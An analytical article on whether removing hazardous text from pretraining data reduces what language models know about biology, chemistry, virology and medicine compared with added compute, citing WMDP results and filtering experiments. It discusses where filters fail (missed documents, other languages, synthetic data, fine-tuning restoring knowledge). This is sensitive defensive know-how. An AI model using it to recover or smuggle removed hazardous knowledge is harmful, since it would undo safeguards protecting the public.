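Without filtering, the ranking by exposures matches the ranking by compute, so the Spearman correlation is 1 even though only exposures matter. If E's developer removes the documents that state the fact, E drops from first place to last and each of the others moves up one. The squared rank differences then add up to 20, and the correlation falls to 1 − 120/120 = 0, even though no model's compute has changed.

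In a larger sample, filtering one model lowers the correlation much less. If 21 models start with a perfect correlation and the developer of the largest removes the fact, the correlation is still 0.73. A strong correlation across many models is therefore little evidence about whether filtering would work on any one of them.

The developers in the 2024 study were probably in roughly this position. *ICCU* notes that the knowledge tested by WMDP overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining data, so researchers can try to remove it from off-the-shelf models without first teaching it to them. Kandpal and colleagues' counts of trivia facts also agreed closely across datasets, although counts of rare technical details might not.

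Compute probably also contributed directly to the 2024 pattern, because larger models can learn rarer facts from the same text, but the correlations can't show how much.

### Measuring newer models

For a model from 2026, even the amount of training compute is open to dispute. The six-operations rule covers pretraining, but some developers now spend as much or more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures. Beam is an open model that uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, and its pretraining data came to 23.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore

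6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. Its main round of reinforcement learning took about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, more than twice as many chip-days. In that round, about four or five chips generated the model's attempts at tasks for every chip that adjusted its parameters, and whether the generating chips count as training compute is debatable. Counting them makes Beam's compute total much higher, but the extra compute went to practice at coding, using tools and searching the web, which may add few hazardous facts. A correlation between compute and hazardous knowledge across such models could depend on how the researcher defines compute.

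Some recent studies compare hazardous knowledge with something other than compute. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) ran the WMDP biology questions on selected models and compared their safety scores on biological hazards with their overall capability. *FUSE* (2026) lists scores for chemical and biological knowledge by release date. A trend over time is even harder to interpret than a trend with compute, because data and training methods change too.

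*FUSE* suggests that broad tests of scientific ability overstate how much a model knows about specific hazards. Of its 3,773 knowledge questions, 138 form an "enabling" subset closer to what someone would need in practice. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 16.8 percentage points lower on this subset than on the full set. Kimi K3, one of the leading open models of 2026, scored 14.8 points lower, so the gap was only 2 points smaller despite two years of progress. However, the enabling questions may just be harder, which would produce a similar gap whatever the models' training data contained.

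### Four open models compared

Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta built for writing code and reasoning about it. Before releasing it, Meta compared it with three open models to see whether the release would add to existing risks. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes results on all three parts of WMDP and on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the VCT, which covers practical troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The table gives the percentage of questions each model got right.

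| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 27.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 69.0 | 25.7 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 23.8 |

The margins of error are about 2 points for biology and cybersecurity, 4 to 5 for chemistry, and 6 to 8 for the VCT, where Meta used only the 101 questions without images.

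Compute doesn't explain these results in any simple way. Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-Coder uses 35 billion and Code World Model 32 billion. Maverick therefore used about half as much compute per training token as the other two, yet it scored highest on every part of WMDP. It may have made up the difference by training on more tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which model used the most compute in total.

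The mix of training data explains part of the pattern. Qwen3-Coder and Code World Model are both coding models, and their developers probably gave them proportionally more code and less science, which would explain their lower scores in biology and chemistry. By the same reasoning, they should do best on cybersecurity, but Maverick, a general model, scored slightly higher than both. Code World Model also has the fewest parameters of the four, so it may have been able to store fewer facts, regardless of its training data.

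The order of the models also changes with the subject. The gpt-oss-120b model shares first place in biology but has the lowest score in cybersecurity, although its last place is uncertain because the margins of error for the bottom two models overlap. If one quantity such as compute determined knowledge of all three subjects, the order should stay roughly the same.

Maverick and gpt-oss-120b are level on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss-120b is 13 points ahead on the VCT. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, and Maverick has no such setting. Reasoning should help more with working out why an experiment failed than with recalling a fact. gpt-oss-120b also scored higher on BioLP-Bench, where the task is to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, with 25.0% against Maverick's 15.9%.

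VCT questions are harder to guess because several statements can be correct, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and nothing else. Human experts scored 22.0% on the VCT, so all four models did at least slightly better. This compares answers to written questions, not work in a laboratory.

On a related SecureBio test, the best scores have kept rising as developers use more compute, but a bigger model doesn't always score higher. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions about routine laboratory work, each with four to ten statements, according to Reflection AI. Tossing a coin for every statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time. In Meta's comparison, gpt-oss-120b scored highest, with 47.4%. In Reflection AI's comparison of 13 open models, the best were Kimi K3 with 59.3% and Qwen 3.8 Max with 59%. Beam scored 48.5%, about the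 same as gpt-oss-120b in Meta's tests, although Beam has roughly four times as many total parameters.

### Why does gpt-oss score so highly on biology?

In its 2025 model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI reported filtering harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data with filters it had made for an earlier model, GPT-4o. Yet in Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on WMDP biology, as high as any of the other three models. This looks like evidence that filtering doesn't work, or that enough compute can overcome it.

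The most likely explanation is that the filter was narrow. WMDP's questions deliberately cover material adjacent to the hazard, and a filter that removed only the most dangerous documents would leave most of that material in place. The subject scores fit this explanation. Relative to the other models, gpt-oss-120b did better in biology than in cybersecurity, and it should have done worse if the filter had removed much of what WMDP tests. Refusals can't have affected the biology score much, because the model declined to answer only 0.6% of the questions. But the filter's breadth remains a guess without figures for how much text it removed, or from which subjects.

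The questions may also be too easy for current models. All four models scored between 78% and 86% on WMDP biology, and a model can earn part of that score by choosing long answers or using ordinary university biology. Meta also used LitQA2, whose questions usually require information from one particular research paper. Scores on LitQA2 were much higher when the models could search a collection of the papers, which suggests that they had not stored many of these details. A model could therefore score high on WMDP and still have large gaps in its knowledge of the specialist literature.

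Extended reasoning probably helps too, since it can rule out wrong options even when the model can't recall the right one. But it explains the VCT and BioLP-Bench results better than the WMDP result. Maverick scored just as highly on WMDP biology without a reasoning setting, so reasoning can't be necessary for a score in that range. Running gpt-oss-120b on the same questions at its lowest and highest reasoning settings could show how much reasoning contributes.

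Another possibility is synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. If OpenAI used text from a larger model whose training data included the relevant biology, that text could have reintroduced some of what the filter removed from the web pages. Meta's scores cannot show whether this happened, because a model would give the same correct answer whether it learned a fact from a synthetic document or from a web page.

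None of these explanations requires that compute made up for missing data. To test whether it did, OpenAI would need a second version of gpt-oss, trained the same way on unfiltered data. If that version also scored about 86%, the filter had little effect on what WMDP measures. If it scored much higher, the filter removed relevant knowledge and the released model did well despite that.

### What developers disclose about their filters

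OpenAI's short statement names a subject and the source of the filters, which is more than we can learn about Beam. Reflection AI gives Beam's peak pretraining learning rate, which controls how fast the parameters change, to nine significant figures, but covers safety filtering of the pretraining data in one paragraph. It lists removing duplicates, removing or masking personal data, and removing sexually explicit and similar material, but does not mention a filter for biology, chemistry or weapons. It says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's did not.

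A reader of the report's introduction could easily get a different impression, because it says only in general terms that pretraining "filtered harmful content". That could mean the developer removed pornography or that it removed most of virology, which would have very different effects on what a model knows about pathogens. A useful disclosure would state which subjects the filter covered, what share of documents it removed from each, and whether it also covered data added later in training.

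Reflection AI publishes the broad mix of Beam's pretraining data. About 35% of the training tokens came from English web pages, 35% from code and 24% from science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Beam trained on the STEM collection about twice on average. The STEM category is too broad to show how much of it was biology, let alone virology, so nobody can use it to estimate how often Beam trained on a given hazardous fact.

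Filters unrelated to safety can also change how much technical text a model is trained on. Developers commonly use simple rules to filter out low-quality web pages. Reflection AI found that the standard rules would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its collections of scientific, mathematical and programming pages. It instead used rules designed for each subject, which kept about 1.8 trillion tokens that the standard rules would have removed. A developer who applied the standard rules to the same pages and replaced the lost text with ordinary web pages would use the same compute but train on much less technical text.

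## What happens when compute is held fixed and hazardous text is removed?

A model trained on filtered data has much less knowledge of the removed subject than an unfiltered model trained with the same compute, and nearly as much knowledge of everything else. O'Brien and colleagues showed this for biology. On one version of the WMDP biology test, their unfiltered model scored 36% and their most heavily filtered model scored 24%, while guessing would score 25%. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reports a smaller drop from a similar experiment at Anthropic. Much of the difference between the two drops comes from how the groups tested their models.

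### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues had to check more than 400 million documents, so they began with a keyword search, which takes little compute. They gave a language model papers from the WMDP removal corpus and asked it to list scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After they dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, 6,178 were left. The search flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms, about 35 million documents, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

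Most of the flagged web pages were harmless. The researchers used a language model to check about 75,000 of them, and it classified only 11% as being on the target subject. To keep some of the harmless pages, they trained a small classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that a flagged document is on the target subject, and the filter removes documents above a set threshold. The researchers usually set this threshold very cautiously, at about 1%.

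Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens of web text and a final phase of 50 billion tokens, half of which was specialist material such as scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. The "strong" filter removed everything the keyword search flagged in both phases. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, removing 4.96% of documents there instead of 9.36%. The models trained with these two filters therefore differed only in the last eleventh of their training. An "extra-weak" filter used the classifier in both phases with a threshold of 50% and removed less than 1% of the main-phase documents.

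Filtering with the classifier in both phases at the cautious threshold added only 0.83% to the training compute. About half of that came from having a language model write extra labelled examples to train the classifier. The weak filter added 0.61%. These figures exclude the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors.

### Why equal token counts isolate the data

Every model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. According to EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the released models, their other training settings were also identical. Each run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than the six-operations rule predicts, mainly because the training software repeated some calculations to save memory. Compute therefore can't explain differences in the models' scores.

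If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter left about 458 billion of the 500 billion main-phase tokens, and training repeated about 42 billion of those to reach the full count. Repeating 9% of the remaining text once should have little effect on a model's knowledge.

A filtered model might also do badly because it trained on less science of any kind. O'Brien and colleagues partly controlled for this with the weak filter. In the final phase of training, they replaced the documents it removed with others that the keyword search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so the model still trained on about as much scientific text as the unfiltered one.

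### Two corrected versions of the test

O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of the WMDP biology test that are harder to guess.

For the first version, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice what random guessing would give. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, which left 868.

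Some guessable questions remain, because a question stayed in the test if at least one of the three models got it wrong. By subtraction, the models must each have answered between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 correctly without seeing the questions. A model that knows nothing about the subject could therefore score a little above 25%.

The second version never shows the model the options. Software gives the model a question and calculates how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation of the text. A long answer would nearly always lose to a short one, because each extra token lowers its total probability, so the software corrects for length:

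score of an answer = ln(probability of the answer, given the question) / length of the answer

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method doesn't work for questions with options such as "all of the above", so O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions and kept 1,076. Random guessing scores 25% on this version too.

### What the filtered models lost

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

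| Filter | Documents removed (main phase / final phase) | Options shown (868 questions) | Options hidden (1,076 questions) | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Extra-weak | 0.94% / 2.02% | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
| Weak | 8.42% / 4.96% | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

With this many questions, the margin of error on each biology score is about 3 points. The models trained with the weak and strong filters scored too close together to rank, but both scored well below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues trained two more models with other filter combinations, and these also scored lower on both versions, so a single unlucky training run can't explain the drop.

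With the options hidden, the unfiltered model scored 11.3 points above chance. The extra-weak filter removed about 1% of the documents and cut this margin by about 60%, to 4.4 points. We would expect this if models learn specialist facts from a few sources.

The stronger filters lowered the score by another 3 to 5 points, although most of the extra documents they removed were probably off-topic. Some of the relevant knowledge must have been in documents that the classifier rated as unlikely to be hazardous. A developer who wants to remove all of that knowledge may also have to remove a lot of related material.

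We can roughly gauge the filter's effect by comparing it with the effect of more training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger model that Meta trained on far more text, scored 46.3% with the options hidden, 10 points above the unfiltered model. The strong filter lowered the score by 12 points without changing compute. Meta's data mix was also different, so the 10 points don't measure the effect of compute alone.

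All these scores come from models answering from memory. Supplying the relevant text with the question, or training the finished model on that text, can restore some of the lost performance.

### Why the score stays above chance when the options are visible

The strong filter reduced the model's score to the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but the filtered models still scored 34–35% when the options were shown. Those scores may reflect some remaining hazardous knowledge or just educated guesses.

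There is good evidence for the second explanation. On the 405 questions that the other models had guessed correctly without seeing the question text, the strongly filtered model scored 49% and the weakly filtered one 57%, so both were still using cues in the options. The unfiltered model scored 73%, so familiarity with the subject seems to make the cues more useful.

A failed experiment supports the same explanation. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reduce a filtered model's knowledge further by adding false biology to its final phase of training. They used a language model to rewrite the papers in the removal corpus so that the facts were wrong. Training on the rewritten papers often raised the model's test scores instead of lowering them. The false papers couldn't have taught it the right answers. The researchers suspect that the papers made the model more familiar with biology vocabulary,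 which helped it pick plausible options.

The two formats can also give different results for models that nobody filtered for this study. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, scored the same as the unfiltered model when the answer options were hidden (36%) but 9 points higher when they were shown. Because the gap appeared in only one format, it may reflect test-taking skill more than knowledge of biology.

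O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether their filter had simply deprived the models of practice at multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one further training on 98,764 exam-style documents, after removing any that the keyword search flagged. Both models gained about 2 points, so the gap between them stayed at about 10.

The hidden-options test is probably the better measure of specialist knowledge, but a model that scores 25% on it may still have some relevant knowledge. A model with a vague idea of the answer may rule out two of four visible options, yet assign the highest probability to a wrong answer when the options are hidden. The filtered models probably kept some general biology that helped them rule out visible options.

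### The cost to harmless knowledge

Outside biology, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. The strong filter lowered the general average by 0.5 points and MMLU by 1.7 points. The weak filter left MMLU almost unchanged and raised the general average by 1.8 points, but nearly all of this rise came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during the final phase of training, so scores on it seem to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering.

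O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text had so little effect, and concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. This seems right for general knowledge, since a model can learn common facts from many other documents.

The loss to biology knowledge is harder to judge. The researchers tested high-school and college biology separately, and left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the WMDP questions. They describe the effects on their general tests, including the biology test, as minor, but they claim no net loss only for subjects outside biology.

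A filter is least likely to damage a model's knowledge of high-school and college biology, because so many documents cover it. But the filter removed papers on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, along with many other documents from medicine and public health. A medical researcher might well notice gaps that a college exam wouldn't reveal. Even a perfectly accurate filter would have this problem, because lowering the WMDP score means removing dual-use knowledge that some researchers need for legitimate work.

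Even with the classifier, the filter removed some harmless documents by mistake, including a discussion of how to protect software from copying and two articles that mentioned Covid-19, one about oil prices and the other about a cancelled basketball tournament. The extra-weak filter's classifier was less likely to remove such documents, but that filter left more of the target knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues did little tuning of their classifier and expect that a more accurate one could work as well while removing far less text.

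### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues set out to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it, from matching a list of names to giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules. They had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they had language models write some. The harmless examples were answers to general chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions.

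Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of a possible 1. The F1 score combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of the documents it flags that are harmful. Checking all the pretraining data with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

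Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier. This should have made the filter more accurate, but the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones they used to compare the classifiers. A high F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a filter will change what a model knows, and the only reliable check is to train a model on the filtered data and test it.

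For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both datasets had the same number of examples, which should keep compute about equal. They drew the filtered examples from a larger pool, so they could replace the removed documents with new ones instead of repeating any. They give the models' size only as "medium" and do not report how many documents they removed.

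The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

They found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy. When they set the filter to remove too much text, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. This fits the worry about O'Brien and colleagues' filter, since harmless text in the same sciences looks most like the text the filter is meant to remove.

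### Why the effects differ in size

A fall from 36% to chance looks much larger than a fall of 2.9 points. The table applies Chen and colleagues' formula to both studies, using O'Brien and colleagues' results for the strong filter.

| Study and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | all |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all 1,273 biology questions with options shown | 52.8 | 39.9 | 46% |
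| Chen and colleagues, WMDP questions with options shown | 33.7 | 30.8 | 33% |

When both groups show the model the answer options and keep the guessable questions, they measure knowledge losses of 46% and 33%. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the hidden-options test, which Chen and colleagues didn't use. Both figures probably understate the loss, because they assume that a model with no knowledge would score 25%, and cues in the options could let it score higher. If such a model could score 28% on Chen and colleagues' questions, their filter would have removed 2.9 of the 5.7 points above that score, or about half.

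The filters also had different targets. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs from the WMDP removal corpus, which includes the papers that the biology questions came from, so it targeted the test almost directly. Chen and colleagues targeted harmful weapons information, most of which WMDP's developers deliberately kept out of the questions. Their filter may have left in much of the neighbouring science that WMDP covers and removed hazardous details that it doesn't test. They also chose a setting that did not significantly harm performance on other subjects, and a stricter one might have lowered the WMDP score further.

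Finally, Chen and colleagues' filter had less room to lower scores, because their unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 27.8 points above chance on the full biology test. They had deliberately included a lot of scientific text in the final phase of training so that this model would do well on WMDP. This gave their filter more relevant text to remove and probably made its effect easier to see.

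### Would the result hold for larger models and real hazards?

Both studies used models that knew little by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the WMDP biology test, whereas the four open models that Meta compared in 2026 scored between 78% and 86%. Filtering may reduce a weak model to chance-level scores more easily than a strong one, because a strong model could infer some of the missing facts from related material. Neither study can show whether this is true, because each reports results for only one size of model. Rathi and Radford, who cite both studies as promising, trained filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes.

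This objection limits how far we can extend the result, but doesn't undermine it. Two models, each trained with 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, had very different knowledge of one subject. The strong compute position, that compute alone determines what a model knows, is therefore wrong at this scale.

Another objection is that the WMDP questions are only stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of papers that experts had already labelled, drawn from the same source as the test. A developer trying to remove truly dangerous details would first need examples of them and people qualified to recognize them, and so might miss some documents. But the most dangerous details probably appear in fewer documents than the material WMDP covers, so a filter that finds those documents should remove more of what the model would have learned. We don't know which effect is larger, and a direct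 test would be too dangerous to publish.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models and the classifier almost entirely on English text. Commercial models train on many languages. A filter that recognizes a technical detail only in English would miss it in a French or Chinese paper, where a multilingual model might learn it.

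## Can more compute make up for missing data?

More compute has not made up for missing data at the scales researchers have tested. Models trained on filtered data get better at the removed subject as compute rises, but unfiltered models improve faster, so the gap widens. However, these tests used far less compute than leading commercial models use, and the trend could reverse if larger models learn more from the small amount of relevant text that a filter misses.

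### Removing medicine at six sizes

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose educational pages because even their largest models did badly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text. Their definition of medicine included clinical information, physiology, virology and immunology, but not psychiatry or public health.

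The study compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops any page that a classifier judges to be medical. A token filter keeps the page and acts only on the medical words and phrases in it. There are two versions of token filtering. In masking, the model can still use the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

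Medical text is spread thinly over many documents, which is a problem for the document filter. About 77% of documents contained some medical tokens, but the filter flagged only 18%, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. It therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and left medical passages in documents that were mostly about something else.

The study measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss on medical articles. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

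Loss may exaggerate the advantage of token filtering. A token-filtered model is never trained to predict medical words, so it could have a high loss on medical articles even if it had learned some of the facts. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss favours masking in this way, so they also gave their largest models exams, after some training on multiple-choice questions.

The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, well below the unfiltered model. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, and neither filter noticeably affected scores in subjects further from medicine. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the US exam, but the difference was much smaller than that between 30 and 7,000.

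The differences between the filters were clearer in written answers. The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat, asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model (up to 20 times less often, according to one figure caption). When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong germs, and the model trained with masking gave bullying and peer pressure as causes.

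### What the slowdown means in FLOP

Rathi and Radford trained compute-optimal models, which by their figures means about 20 tokens per parameter (they describe 4.8 billion tokens as four times the optimum for a 61-million-parameter model). The largest model has 1.82 billion parameters, so it would have trained on about 36.3 billion tokens:

6 × (1.82 × 10^9) × (36.3 × 10^9) ≈ 4.0 × 10^20 FLOP.

Dividing the filtered model's training compute by the slowdown gives the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The last column gives the size of a compute-optimal model trained with that much compute.

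| Filter | Compute of the filtered model | Compute of an equally good unfiltered model | Size of that unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.0 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 330 million parameters |
| Tokens, removed | 4.0 × 10^20 | 5.7 × 10^16 | 22 million parameters |

In medicine, the token-filtered model was therefore about as good as an unfiltered model with roughly 1/80 of its parameters. The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than the 30-fold one because it implies an unfiltered run of 5.7 × 10^16 FLOP, which would use about an eighth of the compute of the 61-million-parameter model, the smallest in the series. The researchers also list a 13-million-parameter design, but unless they used it as a comparison, they must have extrapolated the unfiltered curve beyond their measurements.

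Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean the model knows 7,000 times less. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.1 (an invented exponent), a 30-fold slowdown would raise loss by about 40%, and a 7,000-fold slowdown by about 140%.

### Why the gap can grow while both models improve

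Suppose that loss on the forget domain falls as a power of training compute C, with

unfiltered loss = aC^(−α)

filtered loss = bC^(−β)

where a, b, α and β are positive constants. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls. Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for their filtered models on medical text, so β is less than α.

To find the slowdown, let C′ be the compute at which an unfiltered model matches a filtered model trained with C. Their losses are equal, so

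a(C′)^(−α) = bC^(−β)

and solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α).

The slowdown is C divided by C′:

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1−β/α).

The filtered models' slowdown grows with compute because β is less than α, which makes the exponent 1 − β/α positive. The slowdown would be the same at every scale if the two exponents were equal, and it would shrink with compute if β were larger than α.

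The table uses invented values of 4 for both a and b, 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β. Compute is in multiples of the smallest run.

| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 3.18 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 100 |

The filtered model improves in every row. Its loss falls to 2.52 with 10,000 units of compute, a level the unfiltered model reached with 100. A developer who filters the data therefore can't assume that the model's knowledge of the subject will stay at the level seen in small tests. A filtered model trained with much more compute could still know more than a small unfiltered one.

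The derivation ignores any floor on loss. Real text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If filtered and unfiltered models have the same floor, the formula still works for the part of the loss above it. If the filtered model has a higher floor because some facts are missing from its data, extra compute eventually stops helping it. The slowdown then grows in direct proportion to C, which is faster than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that both exponents stay constant, which may not hold if large models learn in ways that small ones can't.

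The intermediate position holds that data determines whether a model can learn something and compute determines how well, so it predicts a widening gap. Under the strong compute position, the gap should have closed.

### Four technical subjects, up to 5 billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at the research company AE Studio, with collaborators at Anthropic, found the same trend in larger models and in subjects closer to real hazards. Their general training data was educational web pages, code and scientific papers. To this they added small collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each collection made up 0.25% of the data.

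Roland and colleagues mainly wanted an alternative to filtering that takes less compute. With filtering, a developer who wants one model with virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else would normally have to train two models. Roland and colleagues added a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each of the four subjects. When the model trains on virology text, the training software always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only about half the time. Much of what the model learns about virology should therefore end up in the module, and deleting the module after training removes most of that knowledge.

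They compared models using a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps the unfiltered model needs to reach the other model's loss / training steps it needs to reach its own final loss.

A ratio of 1 means the other model does as well as the unfiltered one, and a ratio of 0.5 means it does only as well as the unfiltered one did halfway through training. 1 divided by the ratio can be read as a slowdown factor.

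The scaling test used models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The filtered models trained on the general data and virology but not on the other three subjects, although a blog post about the work by Roland and colleagues describes virology as the removed subject. The filtered models' compute ratio fell as size increased on the removed subjects but stayed close to 1 on general text. The models with deleted modules closely matched the filtered models at every size.

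Roland and colleagues suggest a reason for the widening gap. A small model is still learning grammar and common phrases, which help it predict text on any subject and which it can learn from general data. A large model has already learned them, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics has to come from text about nuclear physics. Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument suggests the same pattern, which would make β smaller than α.

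The slowdowns in this study are much smaller than the ones for medicine. At 200 million parameters, one of the methods compared with filtering had a compute ratio of 0.61 on the removed subjects, which is a 1.6-fold slowdown. That method adds removable parts to a model trained only on general text. Part of the difference comes from the measure, which uses an unfinished model of the same size for comparison instead of a smaller model trained to completion.

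The data probably matters more. Medicine was a large part of the training text for Rathi and Radford's unfiltered models, whereas each of these four subjects was only 1/400 of the total, so this study's unfiltered models had less to learn from. The general data also included FineWeb-Edu, the collection in which Rathi and Radford flagged 18% of documents as medical. The researchers removed Lisp from the general code but do not describe any similar cleaning of the web pages, so a model meant to have no virology data probably still trained on many pages about viruses.

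Roland and colleagues ran each method only once at 2 billion parameters and above, and they measured loss, not answers to questions. They also point out in the blog post that the gap widens only relative to an unfiltered model. In absolute terms, their larger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones.

### What if the filter misses some of the text?

GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases in English documents, which shows that a model can learn from scattered fragments. A filter for French documents would have kept those pages, since they were almost entirely English. But French may be unusually easy to learn this way, because it has a lot in common with English and the English around a phrase often explains it. A technical measurement can't be worked out from similar measurements in the same way.

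Text that a filter misses could matter more as models grow. A filter that misses a fixed share of the relevant documents lets more of them through when the model trains on more documents. Larger models can also learn rarer facts. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model with ten times the parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer. If that rule held generally, a filter that caught 95% of the statements of a fact would make the fact 20 times rarer, and a model with about 14 times the parameters could still learn it. Training that model at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 180 times the compute. If the filter caught 99%, it would take about 3,000 times the compute.

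On this reasoning, unless the filter missed nothing, the slowdown for any one fact would level off at a limit that depends on the share of text the filter misses. The figures are very rough, since the rule comes from small models and invented biographies. The 7,000-fold slowdown is above the limit for a filter that misses 1%, and Rathi and Radford's token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. These results don't necessarily contradict the reasoning, because the missed tokens may have been the least informative ones, and loss measures more than the number of facts a model has learned.

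Rathi and Radford tested mislabelling directly by randomly switching some of the classifier's labels between "medical" and "not medical". They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Further errors did less damage, presumably because the filter already had little effect.

A stricter threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. A filter set to remove more tokens caught nearly all the medical text, but also a lot of harmless text. Larger models could still learn other subjects from what was left, so the strategy worked better as model size increased, though it made models of every size somewhat worse at those subjects. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training instead of at the start.

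These results support filtering at larger scales only if the classifier's errors stay about as harmful as they were in small models. Random errors may also not represent real ones well. A real filter is more likely to miss a whole category, such as papers in one language or tables in one format. A model could then train on many clear statements of the same fact, whereas random errors would have let through only a few scattered words.

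Roland and colleagues tested a much larger labeling failure, with labels for only half of the training data. They treated all unlabeled text as general text, as a filter would have to. At 400 million parameters, the filtered model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, meaning it did as well on them as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. The half of the specialist text that stayed in the training data gave the model most of the benefit of the full set.

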